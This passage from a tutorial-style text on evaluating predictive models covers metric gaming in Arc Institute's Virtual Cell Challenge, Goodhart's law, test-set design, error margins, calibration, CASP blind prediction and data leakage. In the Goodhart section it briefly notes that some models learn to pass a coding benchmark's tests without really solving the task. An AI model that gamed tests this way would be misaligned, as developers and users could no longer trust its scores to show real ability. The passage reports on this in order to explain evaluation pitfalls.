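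MAE would normally penalize this. The average error per gene is 3 for the original prediction, 4 for a prediction of no change, and 96 for the enlarged one. But if teams lose nothing for doing worse than the baseline, raising the error to 96 only removes the small credit they had for an error below 4, and most teams had no such credit.

*Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the derivation and also shows how much the definition of distance matters on real data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues used the measured effects of 115 suppressions in a leukaemia cell line, unchanged, as predictions for the contest's stem cells. With Arc's distance, PDS was barely above 0.5, so the predictions looked almost random. With cosine similarity, which depends only on the direction of an effect, the same predictions scored nearly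 0.8.

Liu and colleagues gave every prediction the same overall size as the true effect, but the scores stayed close to 0.5. The reason is easiest to see with straight-line distance. Suppose a prediction has the correct length, $L$, but its direction differs from the truth by an angle $\theta$. Its distance from the truth is $2L\sin(\theta/2)$. The effect of another suppression that does almost nothing lies near zero, about $L$ from the prediction. The truth is closer only if $\theta$ is less than 60 degrees, so a prediction with a roughly correct direction can be closer to every weak effect than to the truth.

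Liu and colleagues argue that enlarging predictions is not "hacking", because the effect follows from the geometry of distances that combine size and direction. As the third-placed team, they have an interest in the question, but their mathematics is right, and Arc also declines to call the behaviour a bug. In the two-gene example, the original prediction had exactly the right direction and still failed, so enlarging it gave the model credit for something it had got right. But a biologist who relied on the enlarged prediction would expect an effect 25 times too strong. Whether or not enlarging predictions counts as cheating, a high PDS is not evidence that the predicted sizes are correct.

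They suggest two ways to remove the benefit of enlarging predictions. Scorers can use cosine similarity, or they can keep the distances but fix the size of each prediction, which is harder to score well on. Neither would test whether a model predicts the size of an effect. Liu and colleagues think this is acceptable for PDS because measured sizes vary with laboratory technique and even with how analysts process the same raw counts.

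### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart said in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. This is *Goodhart's law*, now better known in a later wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

Among models not tuned to PDS, a higher score probably indicates that a model has captured more of what distinguishes one suppression from another. Once teams can try different multipliers and keep the best, scores also depend on who found a good multiplier, so a high score is weaker evidence of biological knowledge. A metric may therefore be good enough for comparing existing models but unsuitable as a prize criterion or training objective.

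This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A training algorithm will lower a penalty in any way that works, and developers who keep the best-scoring version will favour its flaws without knowing what they are. Models that learn to pass a coding benchmark's tests without solving the task are another example.

### The 2026 redesign

Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) also warns that scoring on a narrow set of properties encourages teams to optimise for the metric rather than the biology. For the second contest, Arc replaced the previous three metrics with six. It also tested six new cell lines, three for the public leaderboard and three for the final ranking. It gave teams no training set, only untreated cells from each line and a list of genes to suppress, though teams could use any other data they had.

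Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, set out how the new scoring works. For each metric $m$, let $u_m$ be a model's raw result, $b_m$ the result of predicting the same average response for every suppressed gene, and $a_m$ the result of comparing one half of the real cells with the other half. The scaled result is

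$$s_m = \frac{u_m - b_m}{a_m - b_m}$$

Predicting the mean response therefore scores 0, and a replicate of the real cells scores 1. The overall score is the plain average of the six.

The new PDS uses cosine similarity, so multiplying a prediction by 100 no longer changes it. In the two-gene example, the prediction's similarity is 1 to the true effect and 0 to the rival at any scale. Another metric, the squared error, depends strongly on size. If $\rho$ is the size of the prediction divided by the size of the true effect, and $\theta$ is again the angle between them, the error relative to a prediction of no change is approximately

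$$1 - 2\rho\cos\theta + \rho^2$$

For the enlarged prediction, $\rho$ is 25 and $\cos\theta$ is 1, so the error is 576 times that of predicting no change. But squared error has its own bias, because a developer who minimises it will tend to understate effects whose direction is uncertain. If a model's directions are only roughly right, with $\cos\theta = 0.5$, a prediction of the correct size has a relative error of 1, the same as predicting no change. Halving the prediction's size lowers the error to 0.75.

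Arc also kept a floor under the squared-error score, so any model that does worse than a fixed threshold close to the baseline scores 0. Wang and colleagues found a further drawback of such floors when they used AI agents to develop a model over 34 days. The early entries all scored exactly 0 on this metric, so the agents could not tell whether a change had made the predicted sizes better or worse. After a researcher pointed out the zeros, the agents also began to track the raw error, and the project's largest gain followed, from 0.134 to 0.179. The other metrics as a group had no such floor, and 540 of the 1,458 teams on the public leaderboard had a negative overall score.

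### A stand-in for the official grader

Teams could submit only two predictions a day to the public leaderboard, but the agents were testing about 45 a day, so they needed a local substitute for the official grader. It had to score predictions for cell lines with known results, using the same six metrics.

The first version correlated with the official score at only 0.24, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It overstated the official score threefold because it used two cell lines that resembled the training data and only suppressions that had strong effects. The second version used the stem cells from the 2025 contest, which were unlike any of the training lines, and the correlation rose to 0.79. The agents then found that researchers had counted about 54,000 RNA molecules in each stem cell, compared with a median of 20,000 in the contest's cells, so the stem-cell data had much less noise.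 When the agents randomly discarded counts to match the contest's cells, the correlation rose to 0.88. A later version, which imitated the final test by holding out nine lines in turn, reached 0.76.

All four versions used nearly the same formulas, so the data mattered as much as the metric. Even with a correlation of about 0.8, the stand-in was unreliable for individual decisions. The last version correctly indicated whether a change would raise or lower the official score in 7 of 10 cases. These correlations measure only whether the two scores agree, not whether either reflects biology.

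### The 2026 results

Illumina (2026), which makes DNA-sequencing machines, announced in November that its BioInsight AI Lab had won. FlowState, a team of two independent researchers, came second, and X-team, from the drug company Xaira Therapeutics, came third. Wang and colleagues, who came 102nd of 807, list the scores for each metric.

| What the metric measures | Illumina | FlowState | X-team |
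|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each prediction is closest to the right effect (PDS) | 0.831 | 0.836 | 0.735 |
| Squared error, corrected for noise | 0.684 | 0.363 | 0.468 |
| Error in the size of change, for genes that really change | 0.440 | 0.329 | 0.304 |
| Agreement on which genes go up and which go down | 0.191 | 0.169 | 0.066 |
| Share of affected genes found while at least 90% of directions are right | 0.429 | 0.313 | 0.319 |
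| Overlap between predicted and real lists of affected genes | 0.064 | −0.002 | 0.067 |
| Average | 0.440 | 0.335 | 0.326 |

Illumina's lead does not depend on one metric, and the contest no longer rewarded teams for ignoring size. But all three teams did little or no better than the mean response at listing the affected genes, and biologists often regard that list as the most useful result of such an experiment.

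DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results, gives Arc's explanation. Suppressing a gene usually caused significant changes in the activity of 22 to 44 others, but on the public test Illumina's model typically predicted about 500 such changes and X-team's 122 to 136. If 44 genes change and a model lists 500, the overlap cannot exceed 44/500, or 0.088, even if all 44 are on the list. A metric that counted only how many of the affected genes a model found would not have penalized it for listing too many.

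The ranking just below first place is less secure. DeepTech reports that changing only the method of turning average predictions into individual cells could move a score by 0.004, which is more than the gap of about 0.002 between third and fourth place.

### How to test a metric before adopting it

Organisers can discover many of these problems by scoring predictions whose quality they already know. Useful examples are a prediction of no change, the average of the training data, random numbers, and a good prediction multiplied by 100 or assigned to the wrong gene. If any of these beats a sensible model, the metric or the rule for combining metrics needs changing. Arc could have run the test with enlarged predictions before the first contest, using only the training data, and it would have exposed both the scale problem and the missing penalty.

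Organisers also need to know the best possible score. Labels contain measurement noise, so even a perfect model would not match them exactly. The score a perfect model would get is called the *noise ceiling*. Suppose the true effects have a variance of 5 and the measurement noise has a variance of 4. Predicting the average every time has an expected squared error of 9, while predicting the true effects has an expected squared error of 4. A model with an error of 6.5 has therefore made half of the possible improvement over predicting the average, even though its score may look poor.

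People often estimate the ceiling by repeating the experiment, but a replicate has its own noise, so it is not a perfect prediction. Its expected squared error against the first measurement is 4 + 4 = 8, which is worse than the model's 6.5. Anyone who took 8 as the ceiling would conclude that the model was better than possible. This is one reason to correct a squared error for noise, as Arc's 2026 metric does.

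For other metrics, even replicates agree only weakly. When Arc compared the lists of affected genes from two halves of the real cells, the overlap was only about 0.40, according to the reference values that Wang and colleagues used. Predicting the mean response gave an overlap of about 0.03. A model with an overlap of 0.20 would therefore score (0.20 − 0.03) / (0.40 − 0.03), or 0.46, on Arc's scale.

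Scoring a model against a ceiling can also make its result look better than it is if readers do not see the baseline. *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* (Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues, 2026) reports that CellGemma, a model from Google DeepMind and the University of Pennsylvania, recovers 49% of the achievable signal on one measure of gene response. The baseline, predicting the population average, recovers 33%, and the best comparable published model recovers 31%. On a scale like Arc's, where the baseline is 0, CellGemma would score (49 − 33) / (100 − 33), or about 0.24.

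Several metrics are better than one because models often do well on one property and badly on another. *VCBench* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models on a range of cells and treatments. In one test on cells from new donors, every model's predicted changes correlated above 0.9 with the measured ones, but the overlap between predicted and real lists of the 50 most affected genes was only about 0.35. In a test on new drugs, two models predicted the direction of change correctly for about 81% of affected genes, but their predicted responses were less than 0.3 times the real size. A third model came closest to the right size but got only 49% of the directions right. In one set of cancer cells, different models ranked first for finding affected genes and for predicting activity levels.

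More metrics also give people more chances to choose a flattering one. Among the top three teams of 2026, FlowState would have won on PDS alone and X-team on the overlap of gene lists alone. Organisers should therefore set the metrics, their weights and any floors before they see results. If they find a serious flaw later, they can keep the original ranking and publish a second one beside it, as Arc did with the Generalist Prize.

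### What a panel of metrics cannot fix

Averaging several metrics still requires a judgment about how much each one matters. With Arc's equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in PDS makes up for a loss of 0.1 in the score for finding affected genes, but a biologist who wants a short list of genes to study would not accept that tradeoff. Publishing the separate scores lets such users apply their own weights.

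A panel of metrics can also miss a serious failure. Arc found that the ten leading models in the 2026 public test predicted responses that were too similar across cell lines. DeepTech reports that the similarity between the predicted responses of different lines was 0.77 to 0.89, compared with 0.55 in the real experiments. The six official metrics score each cell line separately, so none of them measures this directly. This excess similarity is a serious weakness because the contest is about predicting what is different about unfamiliar cells. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said at the prize-giving that the models did not yet add much information beyond real measurements from another cell line.

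All six metrics also rely on the same experiments and cannot show whether RNA counts are the right target, or whether a model that predicts them well would help anyone find a drug. To test that, researchers have to use the predictions for their intended purpose. CellGemma's developers, for example, used the model to search for compounds that would increase a protein on thyroid cancer cells, so that engineered immune cells could recognise and kill them. In laboratory tests, some compounds that were not in the training data increased both the protein and the killing, though the effects varied between cell lines. These results show that the model can be useful, but measuring how useful would require comparing its success rate with that of compounds chosen by a simpler method.

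## Building a held-out test and reading its result

Once developers have chosen a target and a metric, they need cases to test the model on. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, describe what may be the first held-out test. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky, at Bell Labs, designed a scanner and used it to record 1,800 handwritten capital letters and digits, one full set from each of 50 people. Highleyman mailed the data on punch cards to Woody Bledsoe at Sandia Labs. Bledsoe developed a recognition method using the writing of 40 people and tested it on the writing of the other 10. The method got about 60% of the test characters wrong.

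The procedure has changed little since:

1. Say which cases the model is for: whose data, from which places and over what period.
2. Collect a sample of those cases and split it into a training part and a test part.
3. Train the model, and make every choice about it, using only the training part.
4. Score the finished model once on the test part.
5. Report the score with the number of test cases, a margin of uncertainty and the score of a baseline.

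Step 3 includes small choices, such as how to fill in missing values or when to stop training. A developer who sees the test score, adjusts the model and tests it again has begun to train on the test part.

A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the model's performance but leaves less data for training. Many people use about two-thirds of the data for training and one-third for testing.

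### Where to split

A random split works when cases are unrelated to each other and future cases will come from the same mix. It can be badly misleading when cases come in groups.

In an extreme invented example, a hospital has ten X-rays from each of 100 patients, half of whom have a disease. Nothing in the X-rays indicates the disease, but each patient's X-rays look more like each other than like anyone else's. The model gives every new X-ray the diagnosis of the most similar one in the training set. If the hospital randomly picks 800 of the 1,000 X-rays for training and tests the model on the rest, nearly every test X-ray has others from the same patient in the training set. The model copies that patient's diagnosis and scores almost 100%. If the hospital instead trains the model on the X-rays of 80 patients and tests it on those of the other 20, the most similar training X-ray always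 belongs to someone else, and the model is right about half the time, which is the accuracy the hospital should expect on new patients.

Bledsoe avoided this problem by splitting the characters by writer. Similarly, if a model is meant for hospitals that contributed no data, its developers should hold out whole hospitals, because X-rays from one hospital may share a scanner and a way of positioning patients.

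Data for forecasts should be split by time, with earlier cases for training and later ones for testing. Suppose a hospital admits 100, 104 and 108 patients on three successive days. If a random split puts the middle day in the test part, a model can average the days on either side and get exactly 104. In real use, it would have only the first day's figure when forecasting the second, and predicting the same number again would give an error of 4.

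Some items are related even though no record groups them. Proteins with a common ancestor, for example, tend to have similar sequences and structures, so a random split leaves many test proteins with close relatives in the training set. To learn how a model handles unfamiliar proteins, developers have to hold out whole families. Arc Institute similarly held out whole cell lines in its 2026 contest.

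A test split should match how the model will be used, even when a stricter split is possible. A clinic that follows the same patients for years will have their earlier X-rays when it reads a new one, so it should train on the earlier X-rays and test on the later ones from the same people. The split also determines what a score measures. In the original data for MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits, the training digits came from 2,000 Census Bureau employees and the test digits from 500 high-school students, according to Hardt and Recht. A score on that split would have measured how well a model trained on employees' writing could read students' writing. MNIST's creators mixed the two sources before splitting them again, so an MNIST score estimates performance on the mixture.

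### Cross-validation

Developers usually want to compare many versions of a model before they use the test part. They can set aside some of the training part for this, or use *cross-validation*, in which each training case serves as a test case once.

A developer with 500 training cases might split them into five groups of 100, called *folds*. The developer trains a version on four folds, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each fold is used once for scoring. The average of the five scores is that version's cross-validation score. The developer then picks the version with the best score, retrains it on all 500 cases, and scores it on the test part.

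Cross-validation can also replace the separate test part when data are scarce. Raschka (2018), in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*, advises against relying on a single hold-out split for small datasets. With only 100 cases, a test part of 20 would give a very rough estimate, while cross-validation uses all 100.

If a developer tries 50 versions and reports the best one's cross-validation score, that score is partly due to luck. *Nested* cross-validation corrects for this. In each round, the developer holds out one fold, chooses a version by cross-validation on the other folds, and then scores that version on the held-out fold. Because each round trains a new model on part of the data, the result describes a training procedure rather than one finished model. The rounds also share most of their training cases, so the spread of their scores is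 not a reliable margin of error. The folds must follow the same rules as any other split, with each patient's X-rays in a single fold.

### How far the score can be from the expected error

Steps 1 and 2 of the procedure make the test data a representative sample, and steps 3 and 4 keep the data independent of the model. The only other requirement for inferring the expected error is enough test cases. If each case is a separate random draw, we can calculate how many are enough.

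Fix a model $f$ before anyone looks at the test set, and suppose the metric's penalty on each case lies between 0 and 1. The penalties on the $n$ test cases are then independent random numbers whose long-run average is the expected error $R(f)$. *Hoeffding's inequality* limits the chance that their average in the test, $\hat{R}(f)$, is off by $t$ or more:

$$\Pr\left(|\hat{R}(f) - R(f)| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

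Let $\delta$ be the chance of being wrong that we are willing to accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the margin:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

For $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 cases, the margin is 4.3 percentage points. If a model gets 8% of these cases wrong, we can say with 95% confidence that its expected error is between 3.7% and 12.3%. With 10,000 cases the margin shrinks to 1.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

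The margin does not depend on the model's complexity or the population's size, but it requires an upper limit on the penalty. Without one, a single enormous miss that happened not to occur in the test could dominate the expected error.

The same formula fails when applied to the training data instead of a test set. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) explains why. For any model chosen in advance, only a small share of possible samples would give a misleading error. But the misleading samples differ from model to model, and training uses the sample to choose the model, so it may choose one whose error on that sample is misleading. In the extreme case, a model that memorises its training data has no error on that data, however large its error on other data.

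Testing several models on one test set also increases the risk, because any of them could get an unusually lucky or unlucky score. The simplest correction, given in lecture slides from Université Paris-Saclay, is to divide $\delta$ by the number of models, $k$. The models' chances of error then add up to at most $\delta$, so the margin holds for all of them at once with probability at least $1-\delta$. The table shows the margins in percentage points at $\delta = 0.05$.

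| Test cases | One model | 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Testing a thousand models weakens the result surprisingly little, but only if developers fix all of the models before seeing any scores. The table's last column does not apply if they use earlier scores to design later models.

The first row is realistic for medicine. In *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck*, Varoquaux lists medical imaging contests with as few as 120 test cases and warns of improvements smaller than the noise.

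Hoeffding's margin is wide because it allows for the worst case. If a model gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong, the usual approximation for a proportion gives a margin of 1.4 points instead of Hoeffding's 4.3. Analysts can also use the *bootstrap*. They draw a new test set of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats, and recalculate the score, doing this many times to see how much the score varies.

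In all these methods, the sample size is the number of independent cases. A test set of 10,000 scans from 100 patients may provide little more information than 100 independent cases if the model tends to get all of a patient's scans right or all of them wrong. Using 100 as the sample size widens Hoeffding's margin from 1.4 to 13.6 percentage points.

When two models are tested on the same cases, the cases on which they disagree are more informative than each model's margin of error. Suppose one model gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the other gets 910. If the second is right on 30 cases that the first gets wrong, and wrong on 20 that the first gets right, chance could easily explain the lead. If the second is right on 10 cases that the first gets wrong and they agree on everything else, the lead is the same but much more convincing, because two equally good models would split ten disagreements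 that unevenly only about once in 500 tests.

### Rare failures

Some failures matter even if they are very rare, and a test may contain none of them. If a model fails with probability $p$ on each case, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. For 300 cases, this chance is 5% when $p$ is about 1%. Seeing no failures in 300 cases therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%.

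As an approximation, $n$ cases without a failure rule out failure rates above $3/n$. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases, its developers need about 30,000 cases without a failure. One failure among 300 cases raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 1% to 1.6%.

A test with no failures is also quite likely when a model is not safe enough. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, about 74% of tests with 300 cases will show no failures. At that rate, a company that used the model a million times a year would have about 1,000 failures a year.

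The same arithmetic limits what a large test can show about a rare condition. If 1% of patients have a disease, a random test set of 10,000 patients includes only about 100 who have it. The margin for the share of those cases the model detects is then 13.6 points, compared with 1.4 points for its overall accuracy. Developers can collect extra cases of the disease to narrow the first margin, but they must then weight the results to recover the overall error rate.

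### Calibration

Many models give a probability instead of a definite answer. For these models calibration, which the health-care predictor had for spending, can be defined exactly. With $Y = 1$ if the predicted event happens, it means that

$$\Pr(Y = 1 \mid f(X) = p) = p$$

Among all the cases to which the model gives a 70% chance, for example, the event should happen in 70%.

To check this, analysts group held-out cases with similar forecasts and compare the average forecast with how often the event happened. If 200 patients received forecasts of about 80% and 140 of them fell ill, the observed rate was 70%, so the model appears overconfident. With 200 cases, Hoeffding's margin is 9.6 points, so a 10-point gap is barely large enough to rule out chance.

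A confidence score that is not a probability can often be converted into one. AlphaFold scores the predicted interface between two proteins, the surface where they touch, but a score of 0.7 doesn't by itself mean a 70% probability. Elofsson, Sagadinov and Viliuga (2026), in *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, convert these scores into well-calibrated probabilities that an interface exceeds a set quality level.

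Analysts use *isotonic calibration*, which fits a curve that can rise or stay flat as the score increases, but never fall. Suppose they sort predictions with known answers into four equal groups, from the lowest scores to the highest, and find that 20%, 50%, 40% and 90% are good. The second and third groups are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives any new prediction with a score in either range a 45% chance of being good. The analysts need fresh cases to check the curve, because it will fit the cases they used to draw it.

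A model can be well calibrated and still be uninformative. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients fall ill. One model gives every patient a 20% chance of illness, which is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to examine. A second model gives 200 patients a 60% chance and the other 800 a 10% chance. If 120 of the first group and 80 of the second fall ill, this model is also perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is 0.12, compared with 0.16 for the first model.

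### Groups and single cases

Developers can check whether a model's errors are concentrated in particular groups by scoring each group separately. Hardt and Recht describe how Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru built a set of faces balanced by gender and skin type, because two existing benchmarks consisted overwhelmingly of lighter-skinned faces. On the new set, commercial face-analysis software made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women and the fewest on lighter-skinned men.

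A model can be more accurate for one group than another without being better at telling that group's members apart, so each group's score needs its own baseline. Hardt and Recht give an example from Adult, a dataset of nearly 50,000 people from the 1994 US census, used to predict who earned more than $50,000. A standard model is right for about 85% of people overall, 91% of Black people and nearly 93% of women. But almost all the Black people and women in the data earned less than $50,000. If 90% of a group did, a rule that always predicted the lower income would be right 90% of the time, and 91% would be a negligible improvement.

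Margins of error are also larger for groups, because each group has fewer cases than the whole test set. If only 50 of 1,000 test cases belong to a group, the margin for that group is 19 points. An analyst who examines 20 groups of this size and wants all 20 margins to hold at once needs a margin of 26 points for each. It is better to decide in advance which groups matter and collect enough cases from each.

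Even good results for every group are weak evidence that a prediction is right for one person. Suppose a calibrated model estimates a 60% risk for each of two patients, but a factor missing from their records makes the true risk 40% for one and 80% for the other. The estimate is right on average for patients with such records but wrong for both of these patients. More test cases would confirm the 60% average, but the hospital would have to record the missing factor to tell the two patients apart.

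### Reading a score against a baseline

Bledsoe's 60% error was well below the roughly 97% expected from random guessing among the 36 possible characters. Chao Kong Chow later reduced the error to 41.7% on the same split. A team at the Stanford Research Institute reached 31.7%, while the simple method of copying the label of the most similar training example had an error of 47.5%. The team also tested people, who misread 15.7% of the characters. The team's model was therefore much more accurate than the simple method, and about half of its error rate might have been due to characters that people could not read either.

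Results were less encouraging in the Fragile Families Challenge, where teams could predict six outcomes, including school grades. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that the best improvements over the training average were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for whether a parent or other caregiver had been laid off.

These scores overstate the improvement that a user would notice because they use squared errors. The square root of the average squared error is a better guide to the size of a typical miss. A score of 0.19 leaves 81% of the squared error, and the square root of 0.81 is 0.9, so the typical miss is 10% smaller than it would be from predicting the average. If predicting the average typically misses a student's GPA by 0.7, the best model typically misses by 0.63. The typical miss is 12% smaller for material hardship and 1.5% smaller for lay-off.

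The average is also an easy baseline to beat. Simple models with a few variables often predicted about as well as complex ones, so a school that wanted such predictions would have had little reason to collect all 12,942 features.

The test set was too small to identify the best model with confidence. When researchers resampled it using the bootstrap, a different model ranked first for grades in more than half of the resamples, and for "grit", a measure of perseverance, in nearly a quarter. The best of 160 scores is also likely to be slightly too high, since it probably reflects some luck. Neither problem affects the finding that every model predicted poorly.

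It is harder to say why the models predicted poorly. One possible reason is that 4,242 families, divided among three datasets, were few for so many features. Ian Lundberg and other researchers also interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on children whose grades the models had predicted badly. They found that some survey answers were wrong or too coarse. The survey also missed important facts, such as the strong support one girl got from people outside her immediate family, which helped her do better than predicted. Other events happened only after the survey had collected its inputs. Better surveys could fix the first two problems but not the third.

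The result also applies to a particular population. The survey followed mostly unmarried parents in large American cities, who were poorer than average, and adolescence may be an especially unpredictable age. In another study, of people in their 40s, predictions of hourly wages scored 0.53 on the same scale.

### Predicting results that nobody knows yet

A held-out test depends on keeping the answers away from the model, which is difficult if they are already on the internet or in a laboratory's files. Developers can avoid this problem by making predictions before anyone knows the answers. This *blind prediction* is the strongest form of held-out test because even a careless or dishonest developer cannot train on a result that does not yet exist.

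CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, has tested predictions of protein structure every two years since 1994. CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment on the Critical Assessment of Techniques* (2026) describes the procedure. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they are about to determine by experiment. The organisers publish the sequences, and research groups submit predicted structures by a deadline. Independent assessors, who may not compete in the parts they judge, then compare the predictions with the experimental results. A few laboratories may finish early, so CASP requires them to keep their data out of papers, preprints, conference material and public databases until the predictions have been submitted.

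AlphaFold 2 excelled at the 2020 CASP contest, where many predictions for single proteins were about as accurate as experiments. Predictions for complexes of several proteins improved greatly in 2022. CASP attributes both advances mainly to deep learning, especially AlphaFold 2 and methods built around it. A high score on proteins whose structures were already public would have been much weaker evidence, since the model might have learned those structures or close relatives of them.

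CASP scores a prediction from 0 to 100 with GDT_TS, which reflects how many of a protein's building blocks are close to their measured positions. In 2024, the leading group averaged 87.6 across the 84 domains in CASP's groups analysis, where a domain is a part of a protein that folds as a unit. The group scored above 80 on 69 domains, but between 30 and 40 on one. The average would have badly misled a biologist interested in that domain. The second-placed group averaged only 0.05 points less, a difference far too small to establish which method was better.

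CASP therefore also tests whether models' accuracy estimates show where their predictions are likely to be wrong. Groups submit these estimates with each structure, and CASP reports that they have been consistently reliable for proteins. In 2026 it extended the test to groups' own estimates for nucleic acids (DNA and RNA) and for proteins bound to small molecules.

Blind prediction guarantees an independent test, but not a representative one. For its latest round, in 2026, CASP looked for structures on which AlphaFold 3 does poorly. These included immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, which CASP calls a major failure area for current deep learning. CASP also included nucleic acids, on which deep-learning methods had usually done no better than older ones in 2024. An average over these structures would understate how well the models do on ordinary proteins, and a lower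 average than in 2020 would not mean the models had become worse.

CASP presented the 2026 results in Rome at the end of November. A team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes, according to *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua (毛 and 杨, 2026). The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel, estimates the quality of the candidate structures and selects the best. The team also came first in estimating the accuracy of predicted structures, which such a system must do well to select good ones.

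The Xinhua report gives rankings but no accuracy figures. The team ranked first for immune complexes, a hard problem, but a drug developer would need the score for each complex to judge whether the predictions are accurate enough to use.

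## How held-out results mislead

Few developers can wait for results that nobody knows yet, as CASP's contestants do, so most test their models on existing data. A good score can then mislead for three main reasons: information about the answers may reach the model, developers may choose among models by their test scores, so that the chosen model's score partly reflects luck, or the model may be used on cases that differ from those tested.

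### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when a model receives information in training or testing that it would not have in real use. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) distinguishes eight types.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| No test set | Researchers score the model on its own training data |
| Joint preparation | They fill in missing values using training and test cases together |
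| Joint choice of inputs | They pick the inputs that predict best across all cases, including test cases |
| Duplicates | The same record appears in both parts |
| Illegitimate inputs | A model predicts high blood pressure from prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs |
| Wrong time order | A model trains on later years and predicts earlier ones |
| Related cases | Images of one patient appear in both parts |
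| Unrepresentative test cases | Researchers leave out borderline cases of autism, which are often the hardest to diagnose |

The last type overlaps with distribution shift, but Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also makes a score too high for the claim the score is meant to support.

Routine steps in data preparation can cause leakage. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a rare disease, and a developer makes 49 extra copies of each of their records to give the model more examples. If the developer then randomly assigns 80% of the enlarged data to training, nearly every copy in the test part has about 40 identical copies in the training part. A model that had memorised those records would detect every case in the test but might detect none in new patients. Splitting the data before copying the records avoids the problem.

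To see how common leakage is, Kapoor and Narayanan collected papers in which researchers had documented it in their own fields. The latest count on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* page, from May 2024, is 648 affected papers in 30 fields, up from 294 papers in 17 fields in the published survey. These totals are not a failure rate for science as a whole. In individual reviews, the share of papers with errors ranges from 18 of 122 in neuroimaging to all 17 in satellite imaging. In AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they suspect the total is a vast underestimate, because researchers who look for leakage systematically often find it in most of the studies they sample. An affected paper's conclusion may still be true, but its test score is not good evidence for it.

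### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also re-analysed research on predicting civil wars. Political scientists had long made these predictions with logistic regression, a simple model in which each input steadily raises or lowers the predicted risk. Some papers then reported that more complex models, such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, did far better.

Of 124 papers, 12 predicted civil war, tested their models on separate data, and shared complete code and data. Kapoor and Narayanan examined these 12 and found leakage in four, the same four that claimed a large advantage for complex models.

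According to Kapoor and Narayanan's 2022 preprint, the first of the four papers, by David Muchlinski and colleagues, used test data in which more than 95% of the values were missing and 70 of the 90 inputs had no values. The researchers filled the gaps with a method that used the training and test data together and treated the outcome, war or peace, as a known variable. The filled-in values for each test case therefore depended on the answer the model was supposed to predict.

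This helped complex models most. For example, one input was agricultural exports as a share of a country's economy, and its invented values for peaceful cases clustered in a narrow range. A random forest can learn to recognise that range, but a logistic regression can't, because it only learns whether higher values mean more or less risk.

To show how strong the effect can be, Kapoor and Narayanan simulated equal numbers of war and peace cases with a single input, which averaged 1 for war and 0 for peace, with a standard deviation of 1. No model can be right about more than 69% of such cases. If 95% of the values are missing, a model can only guess in those cases, so its accuracy should fall to about 51%. But when Kapoor and Narayanan deleted values and filled them in by the flawed method, the measured accuracy rose as they deleted more.

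Michael Colaresi and Zuhaib Mahmood, and separately Yu Wang, reused training data that Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in this way. The table shows the *AUC* of the best model of each kind in Kapoor and Narayanan's reruns. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen war case a higher risk than a randomly chosen peace case. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

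| Paper | Complex model, with leakage | Logistic regression, with leakage | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Yu Wang (2019) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The fourth paper, by Aaron Kaufman and colleagues, had a simpler error. Its inputs included variables that recorded the civil wars its models were meant to predict, such as one marking the start of a war. Its best models were right 99% of the time, compared with 86.1% for always predicting peace. Without those inputs, the best accuracy was 97.5%, the same as for predicting that each country would repeat the previous year's outcome.

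The corrected scores are still poor estimates of how predictable civil wars are, because 95% of the values in the test data are missing. Kapoor and Narayanan changed only what they needed to remove the leakage, and they do not endorse testing on such data.

A near-perfect score on a hard problem is a common warning sign, especially when the researchers used a weak baseline. But reviewers cannot rely on spotting leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan say that nobody could have caught any of the four errors by reading the papers alone. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* mentions a 2020 cancer paper in *Nature* that gathered over 600 citations before anyone found its leakage.

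The main remedy is to make every choice from the training part alone, as described earlier. Developers should also check whether each input's value would be available when the prediction is made. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a 21-question form in which researchers justify these choices in writing. They found that the form would have exposed all four errors, but a reviewer can check the answers only if the researchers share their code and data.

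### Test items that resemble training items

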